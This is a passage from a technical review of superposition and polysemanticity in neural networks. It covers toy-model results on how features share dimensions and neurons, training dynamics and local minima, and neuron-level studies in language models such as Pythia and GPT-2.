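Recovering the active features on every possible input is much harder, because the active features might be the ones whose overlaps add up. For columns of equal length whose overlaps all have the same size, the paper calculates the exact limit on the number of active features, which grows only as √m. In one example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7. The network recovers one particular set of six active features, but it can recover every possible set only when at most three features are active.

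The width a layer needs also depends on the decoder. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that works for every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features. Sparse optimisation, which searches for a small set of features that could have produced the hidden vector, can succeed with a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. A network with one ReLU step cannot run this search, but on typical inputs the width it needs can grow at close to the same rate.

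### Using weight decay to vary sharing

In the studies so far, the data and the width determine how much features share dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) controls sharing directly through weight decay, which allows comparisons between networks trained on the same data. Positive weight decay shrinks the columns, and the network stores roughly the m most frequent features. When the setting is negative, which the paper calls weight growth, training pulls every column towards length 1 and the network stores nearly all the features.

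The experiments used 10,240 features and tested three patterns in which feature frequency fell with rank. When few features shared dimensions, the loss was close to the total contribution of the dropped features, so how it changed with layer width m depended on how the frequencies fell. If the frequency of the feature at rank i fell as i^(−a), with a above 1, the loss fell approximately as m^(1−a). With extensive sharing, the loss fell approximately as 1/m for all three patterns, and it was lower than with little sharing at the same width.

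This pattern does not hold when frequencies are very unequal. In m dimensions, at most m(m + 1)/2 columns can have overlaps that are all equal and as small as possible. In the trained networks, about m^2/2 frequent features had small overlaps, and the rest had larger ones. In the runs with extensive sharing, the loss fell as 1/m for a up to about 1.5, and approximately as m^(−2(a−1)) for larger a. Liu and colleagues describe this rule as an observation because they did not solve the model, and they cannot predict the exact value of a at which the change happens.

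These experiments show what happens when features share dimensions extensively, but not whether minimizing reconstruction error alone would lead to that sharing, because weight growth favors storing every feature regardless of its effect on the error. The critical-width experiments used no weight decay, so they address this question more directly.

The studies also differ on column length. Frequent features had longer columns than rare ones in the study with weight growth, but shorter ones in the study without weight decay. The push towards length 1 and the steeper frequencies in the first case might explain this difference. In both studies, frequent features received smaller overlaps. Liu and colleagues also found that the loss grew in proportion to E, whereas the critical-width theory predicts nearly quadratic growth. Their test used 1,000 features with frequencies proportional to 1/i,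 which limits E to about 7.5, so the test may fall outside the theory's range.

### Evidence from language models

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with models ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or part of a word, as one feature. They used the token's row in the language model head, the final matrix that turns the hidden vector into a score for every token, as the feature's direction.

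The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. After allowing for a constant that depends on the model family and the test data, the loss fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). Published results for another family, Chinchilla, imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the toy model's exponent of 1.

The measured overlaps do not show that training arranged the tokens carefully or gave frequent ones more space, because random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. A vocabulary of over 50,000 tokens also has to overlap in a few thousand dimensions unless the model ignores most of the tokens. Tokens are easy to count, but they may not be the features inside the model.

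The loss may also have other causes. The toy model leaves out the layers that process the text, and wider language models are usually deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss must come from this processing, and they argue that this part may fall at a similar rate. They did not establish why language models share dimensions so extensively without weight growth, but they suggest that the different loss function, or a layer wide enough for m^2/2 to exceed the number of tokens, might contribute.

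Distillation, in which a smaller "student" network learns to imitate a larger one, offers a test closer to the critical width. *Emergent phases of superposition* cites *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026), which reports that the loss of students below a critical width stops improving at a floor. Sarkar and Deka took this width, which grows as E log(n/E), from the theory of recovering sparse signals, and they attribute the floor to features that the student has dropped. A narrow student also has less room for computation, so the floor alone does not show that it dropped features because they no longer fit.

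## When training misses the best allocation

The phase diagrams and the allocation rule describe the weights with the lowest loss. The usual way to look for them is gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, where every small change raises the loss even though better weights exist elsewhere.

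### Why there are several minima near a boundary

Two features in one dimension are enough to produce this problem. Suppose both features are very rare, and the extra feature's importance is only 0.45 times the density p. The first feature matters far more, so its weight stays close to 1. If the extra feature has weight −s, the largest terms in the loss are

p^2 [0.15(1 − s^2)^2 + s^2/3 − s^3/6].

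The first term is the error on the extra feature when it fires alone. The other two are the average damage to the first feature when both fire.

| Size of the extra weight, s | Loss divided by p^2 | What gradient descent does there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1500 | Stops (local minimum) |
| 1/6 | 0.1503 | Moves away in either direction (local maximum) |
| 2/3 | 0.1451 | Stops (lowest loss) |
| 1 | 0.1667 | Shortens the weight towards 2/3 |

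A network that starts with s below 1/6 drops the extra feature, while one that starts above 1/6 stores it. The data and the importances are the same in both cases. (Sharing wins here at an importance slightly below the earlier boundary of p/2, because that boundary assumed full-length columns.)

In this approximation, both minima exist only when the extra feature's importance is between about 0.42p and 0.5p. Below that range the network always drops the feature, and above it the solution that ignores the feature is no longer stable. Two minima appear near the boundary because each arrangement stays stable somewhat past the point where the other becomes better. McGrath's bias-free loss surfaces also had two low points in places. *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity*, a conference talk by Ashour, applies catastrophe theory, the study of how such minima appear and vanish,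 to toy models.

Larger shapes behave the same way. Near the density where the lowest-loss arrangement changes from a pentagon to two antipodal pairs, some runs ended in the arrangement with the higher loss. Elhage and colleagues plotted these runs too, which let them trace each arrangement's loss curve on both sides of the point where the curves cross.

*Toy Models of Superposition* reports that models with two hidden dimensions were much harder to train than models with three. It doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is how columns change places. In a plane, either two columns have to point in the same direction at some moment, which causes strong interference, or one of them has to shrink. In three dimensions, one can go around the other.

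Retraining helps only if some runs find the best solution. If one run in 20 finds it, ten runs will all miss it 60% of the time, and 100 runs less than 1% of the time. For a small network with a ReLU in its hidden layer, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 copies for each example and showed the one with the lowest loss. Typical solutions were often similar but less regular. The researchers' phase diagrams averaged nine of ten runs, so the diagrams are closer to what training usually reaches than to the optimum.

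### Jumps during training

Features can also change their share of a dimension several times before training ends. Elhage and colleagues followed one network with many identical features, all of which ended up in antipodal pairs. Along the way, some features jumped from one fraction of a dimension to another, and some swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at each jump, very slightly at the first and more at the second. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger networks are made up of many small jumps like these.

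One network had to represent six features in three dimensions, with the features split into two correlated sets of three. It first learned a linear solution, like principal component analysis, and then moved to a better nonlinear one in distinct stages. The feature directions usually ended up forming an octahedron, with features from different sets at opposite corners, but the steps leading to it varied between runs.

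A flat loss curve is weak evidence that the allocation is final. A feature that appears to be ignored, or to share a dimension, during a plateau may get a different fraction of a dimension after the next sudden drop in loss.

### Polygons where training pauses

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked out where these plateaus lie for a network small enough to analyse. The network is the usual ReLU autoencoder, with six equally important features and two hidden dimensions. Exactly one feature is active on each input, as in the limit of very sparse data, and its value is between 0 and 1.

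In this limit the loss has an exact formula, which Chen and colleagues used to find critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. A critical point can be a minimum, but it can also be a saddle, from which the loss can still decrease in some direction. Many of these points are regular polygons. In a standard polygon with k corners, k columns have equal lengths and equal angles between neighbors, and the other columns are zero.

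| Arrangement | Length of each stored column | Bias of each stored feature | Features dropped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.111 |
| Pentagon | 1.17 | −0.28 | 1 | 0.069 |
| Hexagon | 1.32 | −0.62 | 0 | 0.048 |

The square is two antipodal pairs. The formula gives its loss, which comes entirely from the two dropped features. Each polygon also has variants. In one, a dropped feature has a positive bias of 1/12, which lowers the loss by about 0.007.

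Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples, starting close to a square to see the high-loss plateaus early. They also started 400 runs from a wider range of weights. The loss repeatedly levelled off at the values predicted for the critical points. One sequence went from a square to a pentagon and then to a pentagon with a positive bias for the dropped feature. Others led to variants of the square in which fewer than four features had working outputs.

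None of the observed networks went from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the hexagon has a lower loss. In the standard pentagon, one possible obstacle is that the dropped feature has a short column and a negative bias, so its output is zero on every input. Changing that column or bias slightly doesn't affect the loss, so gradient descent doesn't move the network toward storing the feature. All six features were equally important, so a feature's absence from one of these networks isn't evidence that it was less important.

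### The order favoured by more data

Chen and colleagues compared this sequence with Bayesian learning, which gives every possible set of weights a probability instead of following a path through the weights. The probability depends on an initial preference (the prior) and on how well the weights fit the data. They asked which polygon holds most of the probability after N examples.

The solution that training reaches depends on both how well it fits the data and how much freedom it leaves in the weights. The local learning coefficient measures this freedom. In simple cases, it is half the number of independent directions in which a small change to the weights alters the loss. A low coefficient means that many nearby settings of the weights work equally well.

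The network has 18 parameters: 12 weights and six biases. Rotating the whole hexagon changes nothing, which leaves 17 directions and a coefficient of 8.5. In the standard pentagon, the dropped feature's two weights and its bias can also vary freely, which leaves 14 directions and a coefficient of 7.

The learner favours the arrangement with the lowest value of

N × loss + learning coefficient × log N + constant,

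where the constant depends mainly on the prior. The first term grows faster than the second, so small datasets favour low coefficients and large ones favour low loss. The hexagon's loss is 0.02055 lower than the pentagon's, its coefficient is 1.5 higher, and its longer columns add about 2.75 to the constant. It therefore takes over when

0.02055 N = 1.5 log N + 2.75,

which gives N ≈ 601. When Chen and colleagues drew samples from the actual distribution, the change came between 600 and 700 examples. By the same formula, a variant of the square should give way to the pentagon at about 380. That prediction is less secure, because the square's coefficient is an estimate and the formula holds only for large N.

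More data and more training thus tend to move the network in the same direction, from high loss and a low coefficient to low loss and a high one. Chen and colleagues propose that every jump during training matches a change in which solution the Bayesian learner favours as data grows. Their calculations support this for most of the jumps they saw and are inconclusive for two. But training doesn't always reach the solution the Bayesian learner favours. With 1,000 examples, that solution is the hexagon, and gradient descent didn't reach it.

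### Two features on one neuron by chance

In the cases so far, there were too few dimensions for all the features. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed that features can end up sharing a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report of this work, uses a tied autoencoder with n features, m ≥ n neurons, and no biases. Each training input contains a single feature with the value 1. The loss includes an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. Because this penalty depends on the choice of axes, it is reasonable to call the axes neurons even though the hidden layer has no activation function.

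At the start, each feature has small random weights on all the neurons. While its column W_i is shorter than 1, a positive weight w changes at a rate proportional to

(1 − ||W_i||^2) w − λ,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The first part stretches the column towards length 1, and large weights grow faster. The penalty pulls every weight down by the same amount. Weights above λ/(1 − ||W_i||^2) therefore grow and the rest shrink. This threshold rises as the column approaches length 1, until only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

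Two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses its place on that neuron. If the signs are opposite, the features form an antipodal pair and, because of the output ReLU, nothing pushes them apart. There are about n^2/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

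n^2 / (4m).

For 256 features, this gives 64 polysemantic neurons out of 256, or 4 out of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths followed the formula closely, including the factor of 1/4. Bringing the expected number down to one would take about 16,000 neurons. Having as many neurons as features removes the need to share, but the number of neurons needed to remove accidental sharing grows with the square of the number of features.

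No two features are ever active together here, so representing two features as an antipodal pair gives the same loss as giving each its own neuron. Strictly speaking, then, training doesn't miss a better allocation, and the starting weights determine which one it reaches. Since all the features are equally important and equally frequent, we can't infer a feature's importance or frequency from whether it has its own neuron.

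A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that the effect would largely disappear if features sometimes fired together. A short calculation suggests that pairs would be hard to break up once formed. If one column of a pair turns by a small angle φ towards an empty neuron, the error from collisions falls in proportion to φ^2, but the L1 penalty rises in proportion to φ, so small turns always raise the loss. Collisions would have to separate the features before each had settled on a single neuron. The respondent accepted that the result depends on features not firing together, but argued that most unrelated features rarely do.

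A pair of features can share a neuron in this network because one makes it positive and the other makes it negative. A neuron with its own ReLU can't be negative, so a pair can't share it this way. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that such a neuron might still serve two features that occur in different contexts, if the rest of the network can use the context to tell them apart.

Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons, like regularisation, can produce incidental polysemanticity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a related proposal by Marshall and Kirchner, in which training noise such as dropout, which randomly silences neurons, favours spreading each feature over several neurons for redundancy. Each neuron then carries parts of several features.

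### Steering training towards monosemantic neurons

If chance and training settings influence how neurons divide up the features, changing those settings should change the result. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested this in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, using 512 features that a fixed random projection compressed into 64 dimensions. They then trained a layer of ReLU neurons to help recover the original features. Each feature was active on one input in 64, so about eight were active at a time.

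A neuron counted as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response, which is the sum of its responses to each feature presented alone. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss at different learning rates (the size of each training step), but higher rates produced far more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that came close to the cut-off.

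The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which filter out weak interference. Jermyn and colleagues turned this observation into a training method:

1. Lower all the starting biases of the neurons by 1, so that no neuron responds to anything at first.
2. Apply weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly brings them back towards zero until neurons begin to respond and learning starts.
3. Switch the weight decay off for the second half of training, so that the final weights minimise the original loss.

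This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate tested. About 65 polysemantic neurons remained, close to the number of input dimensions, and together they made a rough linear estimate of the features. The effect on the loss depended on the number of neurons.

| Neurons, for 512 features | Loss compared with ordinary starting biases |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
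| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Slightly lower |

Adding neurons beyond 512 hardly reduced the loss further, but it increased the number of monosemantic neurons. So with more neurons than features, the method does not reduce accuracy, although the larger layer takes more computation. With fewer neurons than features, features have to share neurons, and the small loss penalty between 256 and 512 neurons fits the idea that sharing is useful in that case.

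The method produced fewer monosemantic neurons once more than about 16 features were active at a time, and almost none at about 128, twice the number of input dimensions. When the task was to compute absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss, but the starting bias did not reliably produce them without a high learning rate or slower weight decay.

Jermyn and colleagues found that an L1 penalty made their networks more monosemantic, which seems to contradict Lecomte and colleagues. The hidden ReLU in Jermyn and colleagues' networks probably explains the difference, since it prevents two features from sharing a neuron with opposite signs, as they did in Lecomte and colleagues' network.

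These experiments show that whether a neuron is monosemantic or polysemantic in a single network is poor evidence of how important its features are. Two networks with the same data, features and loss can differ in how many features have their own neuron just because their learning rates differ. When features varied in frequency, the number of monosemantic neurons also kept rising with further training after the loss had levelled off, probably because the network was still learning the rarest features.

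### Comparing networks to rule out chance

Retraining the same network with different starting weights can help separate chance from other causes. With 256 features and 256 neurons, the incidental account predicts that a given pair of features shares a neuron in one network out of 512. Each network should therefore have about 64 such pairs, but two networks should have an average of about 0.12 pairs in common. Even a few repeated pairs would be hard to explain by chance.

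Elhage and colleagues considered detecting polysemantic neurons by comparing networks, on the assumption that the neurons would group different features in each network. But correlated data can make the groupings repeat. Gong, Lai and colleagues report in *Signal in the Noise* that polysemantic structure in language models carries over between architectures and training methods, and they conclude that it is not random. This is evidence against chance as the main cause of the structure they studied, but it doesn't show that importance is the cause.

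A neuron's type can also be misjudged in language models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that when a neuron activates on inputs about several concepts, those inputs may all contain the same word. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and about money would look polysemantic, but it may only be detecting the word. In that case, no two features are competing for the neuron, and its response to both meanings is not evidence of how important either one is.

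## From dedicated dimensions to dedicated neurons

A feature can have a dimension to itself without having a neuron to itself. In the earlier example of two perpendicular feature directions turned by 45 degrees, the columns are

W_1 = (0.71, 0.71) and W_2 = (0.71, −0.71)

where 0.71 stands for 1/√2. The columns don't overlap, so each feature has a capacity of 1. But the first hidden coordinate is 0.71(x_1 + x_2) and the second is 0.71(x_1 − x_2). If these coordinates are neurons, both are polysemantic even though neither feature shares its dimension.

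### Why an activation function favours the axes

Rotating the columns doesn't change the outputs when the hidden layer is linear, but it can when the layer has a ReLU. Suppose the second feature is 1 and the first is 0. The hidden values are 0.71 and −0.71 before the ReLU, and 0.71 and 0 after it. Decoding with W^T then gives 0.5 for both features. An input with both features at 0.5 produces the same hidden values, so no decoder could recover both inputs. With columns along the axes, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the network reproduces every input exactly, because the features are never negative and the ReLU leaves them unchanged.

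A similar argument applies to larger layers without a hidden bias. For the ReLU to leave every hidden value unchanged, W cannot contain negative weights, because a feature with a negative weight to a neuron would make that neuron's value negative whenever the feature fired alone. Two columns without negative entries are perpendicular only if no neuron has a nonzero weight in both. So if all the columns are perpendicular and the ReLU changes nothing, each neuron responds to at most one feature.

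Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its architecture makes the axes special, but that this does not guarantee that features line up with neurons. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives several reasons why they might not. One is that training can stop at a solution with a slightly higher loss, which is more likely when features are sparse. If misalignment causes errors only when two features fire together, and each has a density of 0.01, the errors occur on one input in 10,000. Regularisation or noise in training can easily outweigh the small gain from aligning the features.

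Some tasks also require neurons to mix their inputs. A network can compute the product of two numbers from the identity

4xy = (x + y)^2 − (x − y)^2.

The post describes a four-neuron network that learned to approximate this, and its neurons responded to both x and y. Superposition cannot be the explanation, because there were more neurons than inputs.

### Rebuilding the input through hidden neurons

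To study features and neurons together, Elhage and colleagues added a hidden ReLU to their reconstruction network:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

*Toy Models of Superposition* used ten features, five neurons and importances of 0.75^i, and kept the best of 1,000 training runs at each sparsity level. When features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. As sparsity rose, neurons began to represent a few features each, and then more. Some networks had both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. The best solution kept the same weight pattern over ranges of sparsity, which suggests a phase change for neurons like the one for features, though the paper doesn't settle how to define it.

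In the polysemantic solutions, a feature typically corresponded to a set of neurons. In an invented example, five neurons form ten different pairs, so each of the ten features can have its own pair. Each feature has a weight of 1 on both of its neurons, and every output bias is −1. When one feature fires with the value 1, its own output is 2 − 1 = 1. A feature that shares one of those neurons gets 1 − 1 = 0, and a feature that shares neither gets −1, which the ReLU sets to 0. The network recovers the active feature exactly, although every neuron responds to four features. Weaker values come out too low (0.6 becomes 0.2), so this code suits features that are either 0 or 1 better than the uniform values in the experiment.

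A serious weakness of this toy model is that rebuilding the input does not require a nonlinear hidden layer, so the hidden ReLU only restricts how the network can store features. An antipodal pair normally can't share a ReLU neuron, but a hidden bias makes this possible. With weights of 1 and −1 and a bias of 1, the neuron's value is 1 + x_1 − x_2, which is never negative, and the output biases can cancel the added constant. The ReLU then does nothing, and the network behaves like the earlier one with a linear hidden layer.

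Elhage and colleagues found that in networks with hidden biases, the biases all became positive. Without them, a network with enough features simulated a bias by averaging over many features. On dense data, for example, the sum of 100 features averages 50 with a standard deviation of about 2.9, or 6% of the average, so it is nearly constant. For ten features, the standard deviation is 18% of the average. They kept their network small partly to avoid this problem.

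### Computing absolute values

A task that needs the hidden ReLU gives the network a reason to use it. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained networks to output the absolute value of every feature, with active features now uniform between −1 and 1. The input and output weights are separate:

h = ReLU(W_1 x)

y' = ReLU(W_2 h + b)

Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative. A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution.

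In the main experiment, a network with 40 neurons computed the absolute values of 100 features with importances of 0.8^i. At two neurons per feature, the layer has room for the 20 most important features, which account for about 99% of the total importance. On dense data, each neuron represented a single feature. When features were sparse enough, the network computed absolute values for more of them by having features share neurons.

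At intermediate sparsity, many neurons in this model were still monosemantic, while others were highly polysemantic. Neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic, and sparsity affected how many monosemantic neurons remained.

Many neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for one or more secondary features. Such neurons can look monosemantic if we examine only their strongest activations. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 for its primary feature and 0.3 for a secondary one, and the two features are equally frequent but never fire together. Half of the neuron's activations then come from the secondary feature, but every activation above 0.3 comes from the primary feature.

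A feature's frequency can also change how its dedicated neurons respond. In the networks Jermyn and colleagues trained, one or two monosemantic neurons represented each feature they examined. When they trained a network with less frequent features, these neurons started to respond at an input value of about 0.3 instead of 0.4. Where a feature had two neurons, the second change in the slope of the response moved from about 0.8 to 0.6. Less frequent features create less interference for the neurons to filter out, so the neurons can respond to weaker signals.

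### Storing two features with unequal weights

Elhage and colleagues also examined one absolute-value network in detail and found a few neurons that stored two features with very different weights. In their example, the input weights are 2 and −1/2, and the output weights are the reciprocal sizes, 1/2 and 2. The neuron computes

h = ReLU(2x_1 − x_2/2)

and adds h/2 to the first output and 2h to the second. It therefore handles positive values of x_1 and negative values of x_2. The table compares it with a neuron that has input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1, leaving out the biases and the network's other neurons.

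| Input | Correct outputs | Equal weights | Unequal weights | Unequal weights with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 = 1, x_2 = 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 0 |
| x_1 = 0, x_2 = −1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 1 | 0.25 and 1 |

The unequal weights cut the error on the first feature to a quarter, but make the error on the second four times as large. A second neuron, which fires when x_1 is positive, corrects the larger error through a strongly negative weight to the second output. A contribution of −4 cancels the error, and anything more negative has the same effect on this input because the output ReLU sets negative values to zero.

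When features are rare, ignoring negative values of x_2 adds a loss proportional to the second feature's importance, I_2. On the same scale, the shared neuron without inhibition adds I_1/16 + 16I_2, which is always worse. With inhibition it adds only I_1/16, which is better as long as the first feature is less than 16 times as important as the second. With importances of 0.8^i, this holds for features up to 12 ranks apart. With equal weights and the same inhibition, the added loss would be I_1, so sharing would not help if the first feature were more important.

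The inhibiting neuron presumably has other uses. If it did nothing else, the arrangement would save no neurons, because two neurons could handle the two features separately. Still, the example shows that an important feature can avoid most interference while sharing a neuron.

### What a test in a language model requires

Testing either predictor in a language model is harder, because researchers have to estimate importance and frequency without a list of the model's features. They usually choose a property that people recognise, such as "this text is in French", and look for neurons that respond to it, but the model's features may not match such properties. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to label the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 automatically. Short explanations written by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, or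 1.7%.

One way to estimate importance is ablation, which usually means setting a neuron to zero and measuring how much the loss rises. But this measures the neuron's importance, which can differ from the feature's. If ten neurons represent a feature equally, removing one may have little effect even if the feature is important. A feature with a single neuron will look more important because one ablation removes it, so using that result to explain why the feature has its own neuron would be circular.

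The measure used to find dedicated neurons can also change the result. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compares two ways of finding neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. One uses the size of a neuron's activation. The other multiplies the activation by the gradient of the loss to estimate how much the neuron affects the loss, since a neuron can fire strongly for a language without affecting the model's predictions much. Ablating the neurons chosen by the second measure hurt the targeted language more than the other language in all 17 models when the effects for both languages were combined. But which language had the clearer neurons depended on the measure.

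A feature's frequency is easier to count if the training data are public, as they are for the Pythia models. For other models, researchers need a substitute dataset, where the frequency may differ from that in the training data. The frequency also depends on the unit being counted, since French might be rare as a share of documents but present in almost every sentence of a French document.

A direct test would count how often each of many features of the same kind occurs in the training data, measure how much the loss rises when each is removed wherever the model represents it, and compare both numbers with how well a single neuron isolates the feature. Little such work seems to have been published. The studies below usually vary several properties together, or measure only frequency or only importance.

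### Phrases and contexts in Pythia

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, an early large study, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a feature from at most k neurons. With k = 1, this measures how well a single neuron identifies the feature.

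The researchers expected phrases to share neurons, because there are far more common phrases than neurons. They tested 21 compound words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of its two words taken separately. For each compound, they found many neurons that distinguished it almost perfectly from either word in other combinations. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

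Gurnee and colleagues expected properties of a whole text to be important enough to get their own neurons. They found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that fired almost only in French text, in code written in the language Go, or in US patent documents. Ablating these neurons raised the loss in the relevant context and barely changed it in others.

The toy models predict this contrast if context features are more important than individual phrases. But phrases and contexts also differ in other ways, several of which the paper discusses. Two different two-word phrases cannot end at the same token, so their features never fire together. In the earlier calculations, such features could share space without interference, whatever their importance. A phrase is also either present or absent, whereas a model may have to gradually gather evidence that a text is in French. That makes the French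 feature more like a continuous value, which is harder to recover from shared neurons. The phrase neurons also came from early layers. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of importance from the effects of feature type and layer.

The ablations also show why the effect of removing a neuron is a poor estimate of a feature's importance. Removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. Other neurons in the largest model probably carried some of the same information, since recognising French is unlikely to have been 40 times less useful to it.

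Single neurons detected some factual and contextual features well only in the larger models, while results for parts of speech and compound words changed little with size. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may also split a broad feature into narrower ones. For instance, text in capital letters might activate different neurons depending on whether it is an abbreviation, a constant in code or shouting. A common feature could then lose its single neuron as the model grows.

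Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the neuron axes were meaningful by comparing individual neurons with random directions in the same layer. The neurons detected compound words better than the random directions did, so the axes were meaningful even where neurons were polysemantic.

The paper is cautious about calling any neuron monosemantic, because rare features are easy to miss. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the others were section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen comparison tokens to affect the score. A neuron's strongest activations can also mislead. One neuron fired on many unrelated phrases, but 16 of its top 20 examples were the same fragment of a group of German words.

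### Importance and neurons that recur across models

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* applies the idea of capacity to neurons directly. Its theory ranks features by importance and assumes that the importance w_r of the feature at rank r falls as r^(−β), with β above 1. Each feature has an isolation score s_r. In the neuron that isolates the feature best, this is the variance due to the feature divided by the variance from everything else. A score above 1 means that the feature accounts for more than half of the neuron's variance, so two features cannot both reach that score on the same neuron. A model with N neurons then maximises

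Σ_r w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ_r s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm makes each further improvement in isolation worth less than the one before. As in the allocation rule, every feature with a positive score has the same marginal value at the optimum. This gives

s_r = (r_0/r)^β − 1

up to a cut-off rank r_0, and zero beyond it. If β = 2 and r_0 = 100, the tenth feature has a score of 99 and the fiftieth has a score of 3. The first 70 features score above 1. Quadrupling the number of neurons roughly doubles the number of features above that threshold, so it halves their share of all neurons.

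The researchers could not measure s_r in real models, so they counted what they call Rosetta neurons, which behave similarly in independently trained models. They compared activations on about 10 million tokens and counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. In models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, the number of matches grew roughly as N^0.5 to N^0.7. Shuffling the inputs of one model reduced the matches to between 20 and 100, with no clear trend.

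In the theory, these exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. The result is compatible with important features getting cleaner neurons, but it does not test that claim directly, because the theory assumes the importances and the study does not measure them for individual features. Its definition of importance also combines a feature's frequency with its usefulness for prediction, so the count alone cannot distinguish between the two predictors.

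The study also measured how selective the neurons were by comparing each neuron's output weights with the directions of all the tokens. In larger models, Rosetta neurons affected a smaller set of tokens more strongly, while the average selectivity of other neurons stayed low. One neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model picked out JavaScript from a mixture of programming languages with an F1 score of 0.98, while another neuron that fired on JavaScript scored 0.09.

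*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, a smaller study, reports that GPT-2 identified the intended meaning of ambiguous words such as "bank" 73% of the time. Ablating neurons that responded to only one meaning lowered its accuracy by 8 percentage points, while ablating neurons that responded to both lowered it by less than 1 point. So the selective neurons contributed to the model's behaviour, but the researchers chose them because they distinguished the same meanings used in the test. The result does not show that more important meanings are more likely to have their own neurons.

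### Frequent and rare features

The Rosetta neurons also provide indirect evidence about frequency. In larger Pythia models, their strongest activations came more often from code and mathematics, relative to how common these were in the text, and less often from general prose and conversation. All the Pythia models compared were trained on the same mixture and amount of data, so greater exposure to code cannot explain the change. This change fits the idea that more specialised features get clean neurons once a model has enough room. However, the study grouped text into only five broad categories and did not count how often individual features occurred.

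*Emergent Specialization* (2025) finds neurons in the final feed-forward layer of language models that have an unusually large effect on predicting rare tokens. These neurons may still fit the simple rule that frequent features get neurons and rare ones do not, even though they seem to contradict it. They affect rare tokens as a group, and a model may need to adjust the probability of that group often, even if each token in it is rare. Testing the rule would require measuring how often the property that activates these neurons occurs.

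*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) compares frequency with a measured effect more directly. The researchers switched off sets of neurons in Llama 2 models that were linked to particular types of fact, then tested which facts the models could still recall. Llama 2's training data are not public, so they estimated each fact's frequency from Dolma, an open collection of 3 trillion tokens. The facts the models still recalled were generally more frequent than those they did not. The difference was statistically significant in the 13-billion-parameter model (p = 0.03) but not in the 7-billion-parameter model (p = 0.11).

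This does not show whether any of the neurons were monosemantic, because the researchers switched off whole sets of neurons and tested only recall. One possible explanation is that the model stores frequent facts in more places, which would make them depend less on any particular neuron. If frequency simply led to dedicated neurons, we would expect frequent facts to depend more on particular neurons.
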